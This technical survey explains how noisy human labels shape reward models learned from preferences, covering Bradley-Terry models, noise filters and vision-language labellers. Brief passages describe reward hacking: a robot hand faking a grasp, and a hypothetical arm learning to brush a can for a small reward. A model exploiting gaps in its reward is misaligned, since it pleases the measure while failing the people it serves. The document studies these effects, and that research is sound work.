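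In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logistic curve another way, from his choice axiom. Under this axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that, if the axiom holds, people choose an option with a probability equal to its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. If desirability is the exponential of the return and there are only two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) reviews other derivations.

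With s set to about 1.7, the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than one percentage point. An experimenter would need thousands of answers about equally difficult pairs to tell them apart. The relative difference is larger for rare mistakes. When one clip's return is higher by 5, the logistic curve predicts 0.7% wrong answers and the normal curve 0.2%. A wrong label on such a pair adds 5.0 to the loss under the logistic curve and 6.4 under the normal one. When the difference in return is 8, it adds 8.0 and 13.6. The normal curve, which Thurstone's model uses, is therefore the worse choice if labellers sometimes press the wrong key.

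### One scale of value

The model gives each clip a single number, so the answers about some pairs determine its predictions for others. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot predict a cycle, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A sensible labeller can produce a cycle by not seeing small differences. Suppose a labeller prefers the arm that keeps further from an obstacle, but chooses the faster arm when the distances differ by less than 2 centimetres, because they can't see the difference. In clip A the arm passes at 10 centimetres and takes 6 seconds, in B it passes at 8.5 centimetres and takes 5 seconds, and in C it passes at 7 centimetres and takes 4 seconds. The labeller chooses B over A and C over B because they are faster, but A over C because the 3-centimetre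 difference is visible. The program fits these three answers best by giving all the clips the same return. It then predicts that the labeller is equally likely to choose either clip in each pair, although the labeller never hesitated.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky found such cycles in some people's choices between gambles. Researchers would have to look for them deliberately in comparisons of robot clips, because programs rarely show the same three clips in all three possible pairs.

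People may also value the same motion differently. Suppose 60% of people value a fast handover 1 point more than a slow one, while the other 40% find it frightening and value it 10 points less. The fast handover wins 60% of the comparisons, so the program gives it the higher reward, although it is worth 3.4 points less on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general proof of this by Siththaranjan and colleagues. They showed that when preferences depend on something the program has no data on, and it draws pairs evenly, the fitted scores rank the options by how often they win, regardless of how much people gain or lose.

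Some recent methods don't assume a common scale. Kim and colleagues sort users into a few groups and fit one reward model to each group, while Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fit a separate model to each user. Both tested their methods on simulated robots with simulated users, so the results don't show how many groups real labellers would form.

### Errors that depend only on the difference

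If the reward is speed, the Bradley-Terry model predicts as many errors when people compare 0.50 with 0.55 metres per second as when they compare 1.00 with 1.05. But people detect proportional changes, so they make more errors on the second pair, which differs by 5%, than on the first, which differs by 10%. The reward model can fit these extra errors by making reward rise more slowly at high speeds, for instance with the logarithm of speed. Going from 0.5 to 1.0 is then worth as much as going from 1.0 to 2.0. That may be what people want, but the labels would look the same if people valued each increase in speed equally and had more trouble seeing it at high speeds.

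Errors may also depend on what the clips have in common. Two clips of the same walk, one with a small stumble, are easy to compare. If one robot is faster and the other smoother, the labeller has to weigh the two qualities, which is harder even if the difference in return is the same. Thurstone's original formula allows for this:

P(A over B) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B))

Here σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the two impressions, and ρ is the correlation between them. When clips share most of their features, a labeller who misjudges one will probably misjudge the other in the same way, so the errors cancel. With both spreads at 1 and a difference in return of 1, the labeller is right 76% of the time if ρ is 0 and 94% if ρ is 0.8. This is consistent with the finding that errors grow as returns come closer, because the difference in return is fixed in this example. An experiment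 would have to vary the clips' shared features and their difference in return separately, which the robot studies so far have not done.

Bobu and colleagues deal with a different effect of similarity, which appears when people choose among several options. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, Luce's rule gives each route a 50% chance. If there are three nearly identical routes on the right, the rule gives each of the four a 25% chance, so the left route loses half its share merely because somebody drew more lines on the other side. In their LESS model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

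exp(R_A) / S_A

where S_A is the sum of A's similarities to every option, including itself. Similar routes then share their votes.

An online experiment tested this with still pictures of routes on a grid. When people saw one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw one good route on the left and three on the right. Luce's rule predicted that 23% of this group would go left and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%. With only 37 people in the group, that result fits a true share anywhere from about 25% to 57%. This range excludes the 23% prediction, so the result is good evidence against Luce's rule, but the range is too wide to show whether LESS is exactly right.

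LESS changes nothing for ordinary pairs of clips, because S_A and S_B are equal and cancel out: A is as similar to B as B is to A, and each is equally similar to itself. The correction matters when people pick the best of many clips, one of the alternatives to pairs that Bıyık describes, or when a program learns from demonstrations, where the person chose from every possible path.

### Mistakes on easy pairs

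In the Bradley-Terry model, errors all but disappear when one clip is much better. Real labellers still look away or press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however easy the pair is. Half of those random answers are right, so with d as the difference in return, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 · logistic(d)

The probability now stays between 5% and 95%, so a single label can add at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The table shows the effect of a wrong label, including how strongly it pushes the predicted difference in return the wrong way.

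| Difference in return | Loss, no correction | Loss, with correction | Push, no correction | Push, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Without the correction, the most absurd labels change the reward model most. The correction removes most of their influence, but it does the same to correct labels when the reward model is confidently wrong. Suppose the reward model has learned to reward speed and scores a clip of a robot tumbling forward quickly 5 points above the other clip. If a labeller marks the tumbling clip as worse, that label will change the reward model about a ninth as much as it would without the correction.

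The 10% rate of random answers is an assumption, and the right figure probably varies between projects. A researcher could estimate it by including some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a robot walking and a robot lying on its back. If people get 3% of those wrong, about 6% of their answers are random, because a random answer is right half the time.

Leaving out lapses also makes large differences look smaller. If labellers lapse at the assumed rate, they choose the better clip 94.4% of the time when the true difference is 5 and 95.0% when it is 10. A program without the correction infers differences of about 2.8 and 2.9, so it rates a disastrous fault as only slightly worse than a bad one.

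### Labellers who are not equally careful

Researchers often describe a labeller's care with a number β, the rationality constant:

P(A over B) = logistic(β · d)

If β is 0, the labeller guesses at random, and if β is very large, the labeller almost never errs. The usual formula sets β to 1 for everyone. This does no harm with a single labeller, because the program learns the rewards only up to a scale. A labeller with a β of 2 makes each choice with the same probability as one with a β of 1 whose rewards are all twice as large.

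This also means that large learned rewards need not reflect strong preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that scaling up the rewards can make the formula match a labeller who never errs. When a reward function fits every label, doubling its rewards always improves the fit slightly, so only the limits programmers set on the reward model stop the rewards from growing.

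The shape of the curve changes when some labellers are more careful than others. Suppose half the labellers have a β of 0.5 and half have a β of 4. When the difference in return is 1, they choose the better clip 80% of the time on average. A model with a single β fitted to this figure predicts 98.5% when the difference is 3, but the true figure is 91%, because the careless half still errs on 18% of those pairs. A lapse correction would improve the fit here even though nobody is lapsing.

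*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates such crowds by giving each synthetic labeller its own β between 0.1 and 10, its own probability (up to 20%) of accidentally giving the wrong answer, and a slight bias towards the end of the clip. These settings produce error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people. But similar error rates don't show that the simulated labellers make the same kinds of errors as people. A labeller who is wrong at random on 20% of all pairs has the same error rate as one who guesses at random on the closest 40%, but a reward model would learn quite different things from their labels.

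A project could estimate β for each person, but this takes many answers from each. If 50 people split 700 labels evenly, each gives 14. Someone who errs on a tenth of the pairs will make 1.4 mistakes on average, and someone who errs on a fifth will make 2.8, so the less accurate person could easily make fewer mistakes by chance.

### Answers that depend on one another

The program adds up the loss over all the labels as if each were independent evidence. But a labeller's answer may be influenced by the previous pair or by a preference for one side of the screen, and a single misunderstanding can affect all of their answers. Different labellers can also make the same mistake. Dandekar and colleagues shifted a whole group towards cautious clips by showing them a crash beforehand.

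Even weak links between errors make a difference. A standard formula from survey research gives the number of independent answers that n linked answers are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

where r is the correlation between any two errors. If r is 0.05, then 100 answers to the same kind of question are worth about 17 independent ones. The program will be far too sure of what it has learned from them. Collecting a few answers from each of many people reduces the part of r that comes from individual quirks, but not the part that everyone shares.

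### Ties

The standard model has no ties, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes, though statisticians have proposed several extensions. The one by Rao and Kupper (1967) adds a number θ of at least 1:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + θ · exp(−d))

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + θ · exp(d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A over B) − P(B over A)

When θ is 1, ties never occur and the formula is the usual Bradley-Terry one. When θ is 2, people call a tie between equal clips a third of the time. If A is better by 1, they choose A 58% of the time, choose B 16% of the time and call a tie 27% of the time. If A is better by 3, only 7% of the answers are ties. In effect, the labeller names a winner only if one clip seems better by some margin, much as an observer in a vision experiment reports a difference only if it seems large enough.

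Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if people judge in this way but have to choose a winner. They assumed that people pick at random whenever they would have called a tie, and proved that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit then underestimates every difference:

| True difference in return | Inferred, θ = 2 | Inferred, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
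| 3 | 2.80 | 2.15 |

Small differences shrink by a larger proportion than large ones. Uniform shrinkage would not matter, because programs rescale the rewards. With θ at 5, a fault that is three times as bad as another seems 3.7 times as bad, so the robot may neglect small faults to avoid large ones.

Adding a "tie" button can solve this only if the program also uses a formula that includes ties. Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip shrinks the differences just as much. Liu and colleagues found that using such a formula improved language models, but other language models, not people, had labelled the ties. Human labellers may also differ in how readily they call a tie, in which case each would need a separate θ.

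### The simulated errors in B-Pref

Much of what researchers believe about robustness to human error comes from experiments with synthetic labellers. *B-Pref* made a set of them standard in 2021. The basic one always chooses the clip with the higher reference return, and each of the others differs from it in one way. The table compares them with how people judge robot clips.

| Synthetic labeller | What it does | Evidence from people |
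|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Never errs | Metcalf and colleagues compared it with a crowd, whose labels matched it on 58 to 75% of the first pairs |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 | People do err more on close pairs, but nobody has established the shape of the curve |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | People do slip, but their error rate on obvious pairs is unknown |
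| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | Untested on robot clips |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns differ by less than a fixed amount | People often call ties, but probably without a sharp limit |
| Skip | Skips a pair if both returns are low | People skip for other reasons as well |

The last row is the clearest mismatch. The synthetic labeller skips pairs in which neither robot does anything useful. In the first round of the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, the walker had learned nothing about its task, yet "cannot tell" was the crowd's most common answer on only 27 of 200 pairs. In *CLARIFY*, people skipped more often when the two returns were close, but the synthetic labeller doesn't consider the difference between returns when deciding whether to skip.

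The "mistake" labeller also makes more errors than Christiano and colleagues allowed for, because its 10% are all wrong answers, whereas half of the random answers in their model are right. The error rate implied by a β of 1 depends on the units of the reward. If a benchmark's designers multiply its reward by ten, a difference of 0.5 becomes 5, and the stochastic labeller's error rate on that pair falls from 38% to 0.7%. The same β can therefore represent a careless labeller on one task and a nearly perfect one on another.

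*B-Pref* acknowledges that each type may not exactly match real people, and suggests combining them. The set was designed to compare learning methods cheaply, and it has been useful for that. For example, tests with it showed that two leading methods coped well with ties and skips but often did badly when labels were wrong. Researchers still use it to stand in for people. Kim and Choi tested their method with these errors in 2026, and Kim and colleagues adapted them to users who rate single clips as good or bad. Such tests show whether a method copes with these particular errors at these rates.

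### Comparisons made on different tasks

The Bradley-Terry model also treats the effects of task choice as noise. This was a problem for Atreya and colleagues in RoboArena, where evaluators chose their own tasks and compared whole runs of real robot arms. If a task is so easy that every robot succeeds, or so hard that every robot fails, the comparison provides little evidence about which policy is better. A policy may also be good at opening drawers and bad at stacking cups.

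Their formula therefore sorts the comparisons into a small number of hidden task types:

P(A over B) = Σ ν_t · logistic(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) · [1 − logistic(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t)]

The sum runs over the task types t, where ν_t is how common a type is and τ_t is how difficult it is. θ_A is policy A's general ability, and ψ_At is how much better or worse A does on type t than its general ability suggests. Each term can be read as the chance that A does well on the task and B does not. The program estimates all of these numbers from the preferences, with no information about the tasks.

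Suppose A has an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0, and neither has a speciality. On a task of difficulty 0, the formula gives A a 37% chance of winning and B a 13% chance. On a very easy task, of difficulty −4, the chances fall to 1.8% and 0.7%, because both robots nearly always do well. The odds are 2.7 to 1 in both cases, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Difficulty alone therefore changes only how often there is a clear winner, and only the specialities can change which robot is likely to win. The formula also gives a large chance of no winner, although the evaluators had to name one.

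To test the new formula, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators score all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in all, and ranked the policies by their average progress. The formula came closer to this ranking than the Bradley-Terry model did. Because the ranking was based on task progress, the result is better evidence about ranking robots by what they achieve than by how they move. Training a reward model raises a similar difficulty, because two clips often begin in different situations, and a robot that starts on its back has less chance to show what it can do.

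### What happens when the model does not fit

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows mathematically that Bradley-Terry predictions become very sensitive to small changes in estimated preferences when some of those preferences are nearly certain. Suppose people prefer A to C about 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. One reward model might put the first figure at 98.01% and another at 99.99%, a difference of less than two percentage points. The formula then gives A a 50% chance of beating B under the first model and a 99.5% chance under the second.

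Labels can't show which figure is right. Even if the true figure were 98.01%, all 50 labellers would choose A over C in more than a third of such experiments. The problem affects any model in which probabilities depend only on differences in score and approach 0 and 100% at the extremes. Programs can reduce it by asking people to compare A and B directly, which is another reason not to rely only on easy pairs.

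Shi and colleagues reported a case in which training on truthful answers made an accurate language model worse. The model predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it was not supposed to touch. It gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they had simulated every combination of friction, delay and position error. The judge was a program that compared two possible outcomes and chose the one closer to what had actually happened in one run.

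Suppose, for example, that the cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. A judge comparing "middle" with "left" picks "left" when the cube went left and "middle", which is closer, when it went right. "Middle" therefore wins half of its comparisons with "left" and, by the same reasoning, half of those with "right". A Bradley-Terry fit then gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, even though the cube never ends up in the middle.

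Before Bradley-Terry training, the language model in the experiment put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred in the given situation. After training, it put 39% on them in one run and 43% in another. More comparisons did not help, because the training was moving the model towards the answer that best fits the Bradley-Terry formula. When Shi and colleagues used a formula that included the judge's actual rule instead, the model put 0.5 to 0.6% on those outcomes after training on the same comparisons. The model trained with Bradley-Terry also overestimated danger. With the safety threshold set before training, it wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, though choosing a new threshold removed most of the harm.

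This bears on robot rewards only indirectly. A language model, rather than a person, judged from text which outcome was closer to the truth, not which movement was better. Most importantly, the researchers used the fitted numbers as probabilities, whose values have to be accurate, whereas a reward only has to make the robot choose well and its absolute size has no meaning.

When the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't match the way the judge decides, the fitted scores depend on which pairs the judge compares. In 107 of 153 situations, choosing pairs unevenly put the outcomes in a different order than their win rates against evenly drawn rivals would have. This part of the result does carry over to programs that learn from people, because they also choose their pairs unevenly, often by design.

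### Why researchers still use it

The Bradley-Terry model has almost nothing to tune. Each extension adds parameters to estimate, and a project with only a few hundred labels may estimate them badly. A wrong lapse rate or a wrong θ for each labeller could do more damage than leaving them out. Some methods avoid the formula. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) presents one that learns what the preferred clips have in common and rewards the robot for moving in similar ways, but such a method makes its own assumptions.

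The best argument for the model is that it may not need to be accurate. If people pick the better clip more than half the time on every pair, enough answers will make the order of the clips clear, whatever the exact shape of the curve. Thurstone's curve, a lapse rate or a different β would change the predicted percentages but not which clip ranks higher, and that ranking is all a robot needs to choose between two movements.

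The condition can fail. Yang and colleagues found that labels for a simulated robot hand contradicted the reference reward on more than half of the pairs, so a model that fit those labels perfectly would still tend to order motions incorrectly according to that reward. A majority can also prefer a motion that is worse for people on average because it frightens a minority.

A correct ranking is also less useful for clips than for chess players. Each chess player has a separate rating, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the ranking. A clip's return is a sum over its moments, and the robot will later combine those moments in ways no labeller saw. If the program underestimates small faults relative to large ones, it may rank every clip in the data correctly and still misjudge a new movement that has many small faults and no large one.

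A robot learns by trying small changes and seeing whether its reward rises. Kim and Choi cite research showing that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give rewards so similar that training makes little progress. The sizes of the differences in reward therefore matter too, and the Bradley-Terry model infers them from the pattern of people's mistakes.

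## How labelling errors change the learned reward and the robot's behaviour

Labelling errors change the learned reward, which in turn changes how the robot moves. Independent errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but errors that many labellers share do not.

### Random errors

Suppose a labeller gives the opposite of the intended answer with probability e, however easy the pair is. If P is the probability of preferring clip A without such slips, then the share of labels for A is

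(1 − e) · P + e · (1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e) · P

As long as e is below one half, this share rises with P and passes 50% exactly when P does, so the better clip is still preferred in most comparisons, but by a smaller margin. For close pairs, establishing which clip is better takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% are reversed, 2.8 times at 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

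Independent errors cancel out in a majority vote. If nine people judge the same pair and each has a 70% chance of choosing the better clip, the majority will choose it about 90% of the time. With 25 people, this rises to 98%. A project doesn't have to ask nine people about every pair, because stumbles occur in many pairs and fitting one reward model to all the answers averages out the errors in much the same way.

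Random errors can still change what the robot does. Suppose a stumble lowers a clip's return by 1 and a fall lowers it by 4. If labellers reverse a fifth of their answers and the program doesn't allow for this, it will infer penalties of about 0.57 and 1.32. It will still rate a fall as worse than a stumble, but a robot choosing between a gait with three stumbles and a gait with one fall will now choose the fall, because the penalty for three stumbles is 1.71. A lapse correction set to the right rate would avoid this, given enough labels.

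### An error that most labellers share

By the same arithmetic, adding labellers makes the majority vote less accurate if most of them overlook something. Suppose the faster of two clips contains a slight collision, and each person has a 30% chance of seeing it and choosing the slower clip. The majority vote will then be right 10% of the time with nine labellers and 2% of the time with 25.

If labellers never see the collisions, their labels contain no evidence that collisions matter. In the earlier example, where labellers subtracted 0.5 points for each second and 2 points for a collision, the program would learn the correct penalty for time but no penalty for collisions. It may even reward collisions slightly if they happen mostly in fast clips, just as it may reward large torques.

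Training makes the gap between the learned and true rewards matter more. Suppose the untrained arm knocks a can in 5% of its runs, which lowers the true reward by an average of 0.1 points per run. If brushing past the can saves 0.2 seconds, the learned reward gives the robot 0.1 points for doing so. The robot will learn to do it in nearly every run, lowering the true reward by 1.9 points each time. In OpenAI's early work, a robot hand exploited a similar gap by learning to look as if it was grasping an object. No published experiment appears to have followed an overlooked collision through to a trained robot.

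Labelling during training helps only if someone notices the collisions. By the time someone does, both clips in a pair may contain a collision, and a labeller who can only answer "left" or "right" cannot reject both.

A learned reward can make a robot behave worse even when the labels are right. Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to synthetic labels for a simulated walker. The model's predicted rewards bunched in the middle of the range, and policies chosen with it earned much lower returns than policies chosen with the true reward.

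### What errors do in simulations

Yang and colleagues changed up to 20% of the synthetic labels for simulated walkers and four-legged robots. As they changed more labels, their method got gradually worse on the four-legged robot, but it continued to perform well on the walker until the rate reached 20%. It still beat the other methods at that rate. They turned some of the changed labels into ties, so they reversed fewer than 20%.

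Labelling errors did much more harm in a test by Cao and colleagues, in which a simulated arm had to press a button. With a synthetic labeller that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and so made most of its errors on pairs with similar returns, a standard learning method succeeded 71.8% of the time. When the labeller instead reversed 10% of its answers at random, regardless of how hard the pair was, success fell to 16.0%, and with 15% reversed, to 2.3%. Random reversals can do more harm than errors on close pairs, though they do less than errors that everyone shares.

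The size of that gap is uncertain because the two tests used different learning methods and training lengths. The Bradley-Terry labeller may also have made far fewer errors. The reference reward for this task goes up to 10 per step and a clip has 50 steps, so the returns of two clips can easily differ by much more than 1, and the formula predicts almost no mistakes when they do.

### Filtering out suspect labels

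*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is a method for finding and removing wrong labels. It relies on neural networks usually learning broad patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, the reward model therefore gives a low probability to a label that contradicts the pattern, so that label has a large loss.

To set a threshold, RIME takes the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update, ρ. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each right answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong one. A wrong label must then have a loss of at least

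−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, this threshold is 2.35, the loss of a label to which the model gave a probability of 9.5%. RIME adds a margin to the threshold because the robot keeps producing new movements, and the model may give even correct labels about them a low probability. The margin shrinks as training goes on. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold and drops those above it, unless the loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the model gave the label less than one chance in 1,000. RIME reverses those labels and trains on the reversed versions.

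An untrained reward model can't be used to judge labels, so before labelling begins, the robot explores on its own and the program trains the reward model to predict how unfamiliar each situation is. On the simulated walker with 30% of labels reversed, the full method reached a return of 741 out of a possible 1,000. It reached 457 without this preparation and 693 without the reversal step. PEBBLE, a common method from 2021 with no noise correction, reached 431.

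RIME still needs more labels when more of them are wrong:

| Simulated task and number of labels | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 30% reversed, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker (return), 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot (return), 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Arm pressing a button (success), 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

Doubling the labels does not make up for an increase in reversed labels from 10% to 30%. This fits the formula above, which implies a need for four times as many labels. The number of labels may also help explain the low scores that Cao and colleagues reported. With 10,000 labels, 10% of them reversed, even PEBBLE reached 93.1% on the button task. Cao and colleagues' baseline, a different method, had only 100 labels for this task in another of their experiments.

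Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human labellers. Five students who knew nothing about robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They were told only the goal. Their labels contradicted a hand-written backflip reward nearly 40% of the time, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME did much better than PEBBLE.

The students' disagreements with the formula were probably not random. If they had been, 100 labels would have been worth only about four correct ones on close pairs, which is hardly enough to teach a backflip. The students may have erred mostly on pairs where a wrong choice made little difference, or had a sensible idea of a backflip that the formula didn't capture. The experiment is good evidence that RIME can work with untrained labellers, but not that it can correct for random errors in 40% of the labels.

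### Three reward models that teach one another

A reward model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its mistakes, because it keeps the labels that match its predictions. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side to reduce this risk. The models start with different random settings and receive the labels in different orders, so they should make different mistakes.

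For each batch of labels, each of the three models selects the 60% with the smallest loss and passes them to the next model, with the third passing to the first. Each model trains only on the labels it receives. On a simulated hammering task with 40% of labels reversed, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Out of every 100 labels, this keeps about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and drops about 12 correct and 28 wrong ones.

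TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy first learns to copy them, then keeps training on them alongside its own experience. With 40% of labels reversed on the button task, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels between the three models raised success to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. Much of TREND's robustness therefore comes from the demonstration, which contains information that doesn't depend on the labels. PEBBLE and RIME did worse than TREND even with the same demonstrations, so demonstrations alone were not enough.

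### Voting out reward functions

The method in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the reward functions that a neural network can represent and discards those that contradict too many labels. It doesn't try to identify which labels are wrong.

In each round, the program draws 16 candidate reward functions from those that remain. It looks for pairs of clips on which the candidates disagree, with at least five on each side, and collects labels for ten such pairs. Each label counts as one vote for every reward function that would have predicted it. Requiring all ten votes would mean that a single wrong label could permanently eliminate the true reward function, so the program assumes a maximum share of errors. If that share is 20%, a reward function needs at least eight votes to remain after the round.

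Xie and colleagues proved that the true reward function is never eliminated if no batch contains more errors than the program allows. This is a strict condition. If each label is independently wrong 20% of the time, about a third of batches will contain three or more errors, and the chance that ten batches will all have fewer than three is 2%. Allowing for more errors is safer but eliminates fewer reward functions per round, so it should take more labels.

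In the simulations, Xie and colleagues reversed a set share of the labels in each batch and told the program what that share was, which favoured their method. With 30% of labels reversed, the walker scored 417 with their method, compared with 277 with a baseline that learned rewards as PEBBLE does and 473 with the true reward. Without errors, their method scored 459 and the baseline 444. When 20% of labels were wrong, assuming 30% did little harm, but assuming none made the walker perform much worse.

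### Errors that follow a pattern

All three methods were tested mainly on randomly reversed labels, whereas people make more errors on some pairs than on others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on what the clips contain. They trained three simulated robots with a synthetic labeller and reversed between 10% and 40% of its labels.

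They chose which labels to reverse in several ways. One method targeted pairs of similar movements, measuring similarity either directly from the recorded values or after a neural network had compressed each clip. Another targeted pairs with very different joint torques, because large torques can make a movement look unstable. A third targeted pairs for which the reward model currently predicted nearly equal returns, and they also combined this rule with each of the others. Finally, they designed an attack on RIME that reversed labels where the wrong answer would be most plausible under the reward model's predictions. The table shows the average return after training with RIME.

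| Pairs with reversed labels | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Four-legged robot, 10% | Four-legged robot, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar movements (direct) | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Similar movements (compressed) | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
| Different torques | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
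| Nearly equal predictions | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Similar (direct) and nearly equal | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| Similar (compressed) and nearly equal | 829 | 267 | 569 | 433 | 523 | 150 |
| Different torques and nearly equal | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |
| Attack on RIME | 898 | 550 | 565 | 408 | 508 | 85 |

For the cheetah and the four-legged robot, every kind of patterned error was worse than random errors at both rates. At the 40% rate, the cheetah earned 309 with random errors but almost nothing when the errors were on similar movements with nearly equal predictions. Across all robots and rates, one of the combined rules was usually the most harmful.

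The walker was an exception. At 30%, six of the eight patterns did less harm than random errors, and even the attack on RIME was comparatively mild. Li and colleagues suggest that mistakes about similar movements may do little harm because similar movements usually have similar returns. They also think RIME may detect torque-related errors easily because the wrong labels have something obvious in common.

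Each of these averages comes from only five runs, and the runs vary a lot. With 10% random errors, the four-legged robot averaged 575, with a standard deviation of 270. All eight patterns are compared with the same random-error runs, so if those runs went unusually well by chance, every pattern would look worse. Results also differ between laboratories. With 30% random errors on the walker, Cheng and colleagues reported a return of 741 for RIME, about twice what Li and colleagues found with a set-up modelled on Cheng's.

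Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no noise correction. At least one of the three did better than RIME in 94% of the cases for the cheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for the four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, this would happen 75% of the time, so RIME came first more often than expected by chance on the walker and the four-legged robot, but hardly ever on the cheetah. RUNE, which encourages the robot to explore where the reward is uncertain, was the most stable method overall. SURF was often the worst. It uses its own reward model to create extra labels, which may multiply the labellers' errors.

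Some of these patterns are more severe than human error. People who can't tell two clips apart will guess, and get about half of those pairs right. But in the test with nearly equal predictions, the researchers reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs. The reward model also determined which pairs counted as close, and it may have been badly wrong early in training. This may explain why errors on close pairs did so much harm here and so little in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

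### Why a filter for random errors can fail

RIME can detect a random labelling error because the labels on similar pairs of motions contradict it. If labellers also get most of those similar pairs wrong, the reward model learns the error as if it were a real preference.

When the model predicts nearly equal returns for the two motions in a pair, either label has a loss of about 0.69, far below the threshold of 2.35 in the example above. RIME therefore keeps the label whether it is right or wrong.

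When nearly all labellers make the same error, RIME's filter can remove the correct labels. Suppose only one labeller in 50 notices a collision in the faster clip. The reward model learns to predict a 98% chance that people will choose that clip, so the label from the person who noticed the collision has a loss of 3.9, and RIME will probably drop it. The model's predicted probability for the faster clip then rises further, and RIME may eventually reverse similar labels.

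The other two methods have the same weakness. TREND's three reward models learn from the same labels, so they can all learn the same error, and passing labels between them helps only where their mistakes differ. In batch cutting, suppose the program allows for two errors in ten labels, but overlooked collisions make three of the ten wrong. The true reward function then gets only seven votes, so the program permanently discards it.

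### AI models as labellers

Vision-language models, which take in images and text, can replace people as labellers. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash compare images of a simulated arm opening a drawer, and 36.4% of its labels contradicted the reference reward. With these labels, a method without noise correction succeeded about 20% of the time, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. On hammering and button pressing, up to half the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

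Li and colleagues tested three sizes of another model, Qwen2.5-VL, on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm.

| Model size | Wrong labels, pole | Wrong labels, ball |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.8% | 29.6% |

The largest model was almost perfect when it only had to compare the angle of a pole, but none of the three models could train the arm to score. Judging the ball's position requires understanding depth, and the goal sometimes hid most of the ball.

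Current models would probably make fewer errors, because image understanding has improved greatly since Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL (early 2025) were released. The tests also relied on images, so they provide little evidence of how well a model judges the smoothness or timing of a movement.

The pattern of errors may hold for longer than the error rates. The smallest model mislabelled 45.8% of the pole pairs, yet the cart still learned to balance the pole fairly well. When the same share of errors was random, the cart failed completely. Li and colleagues found that the model's mistakes were mostly on similar images, so its labels were still useful when the images differed a lot. The larger models had only one run each, so comparisons between sizes are much less certain.

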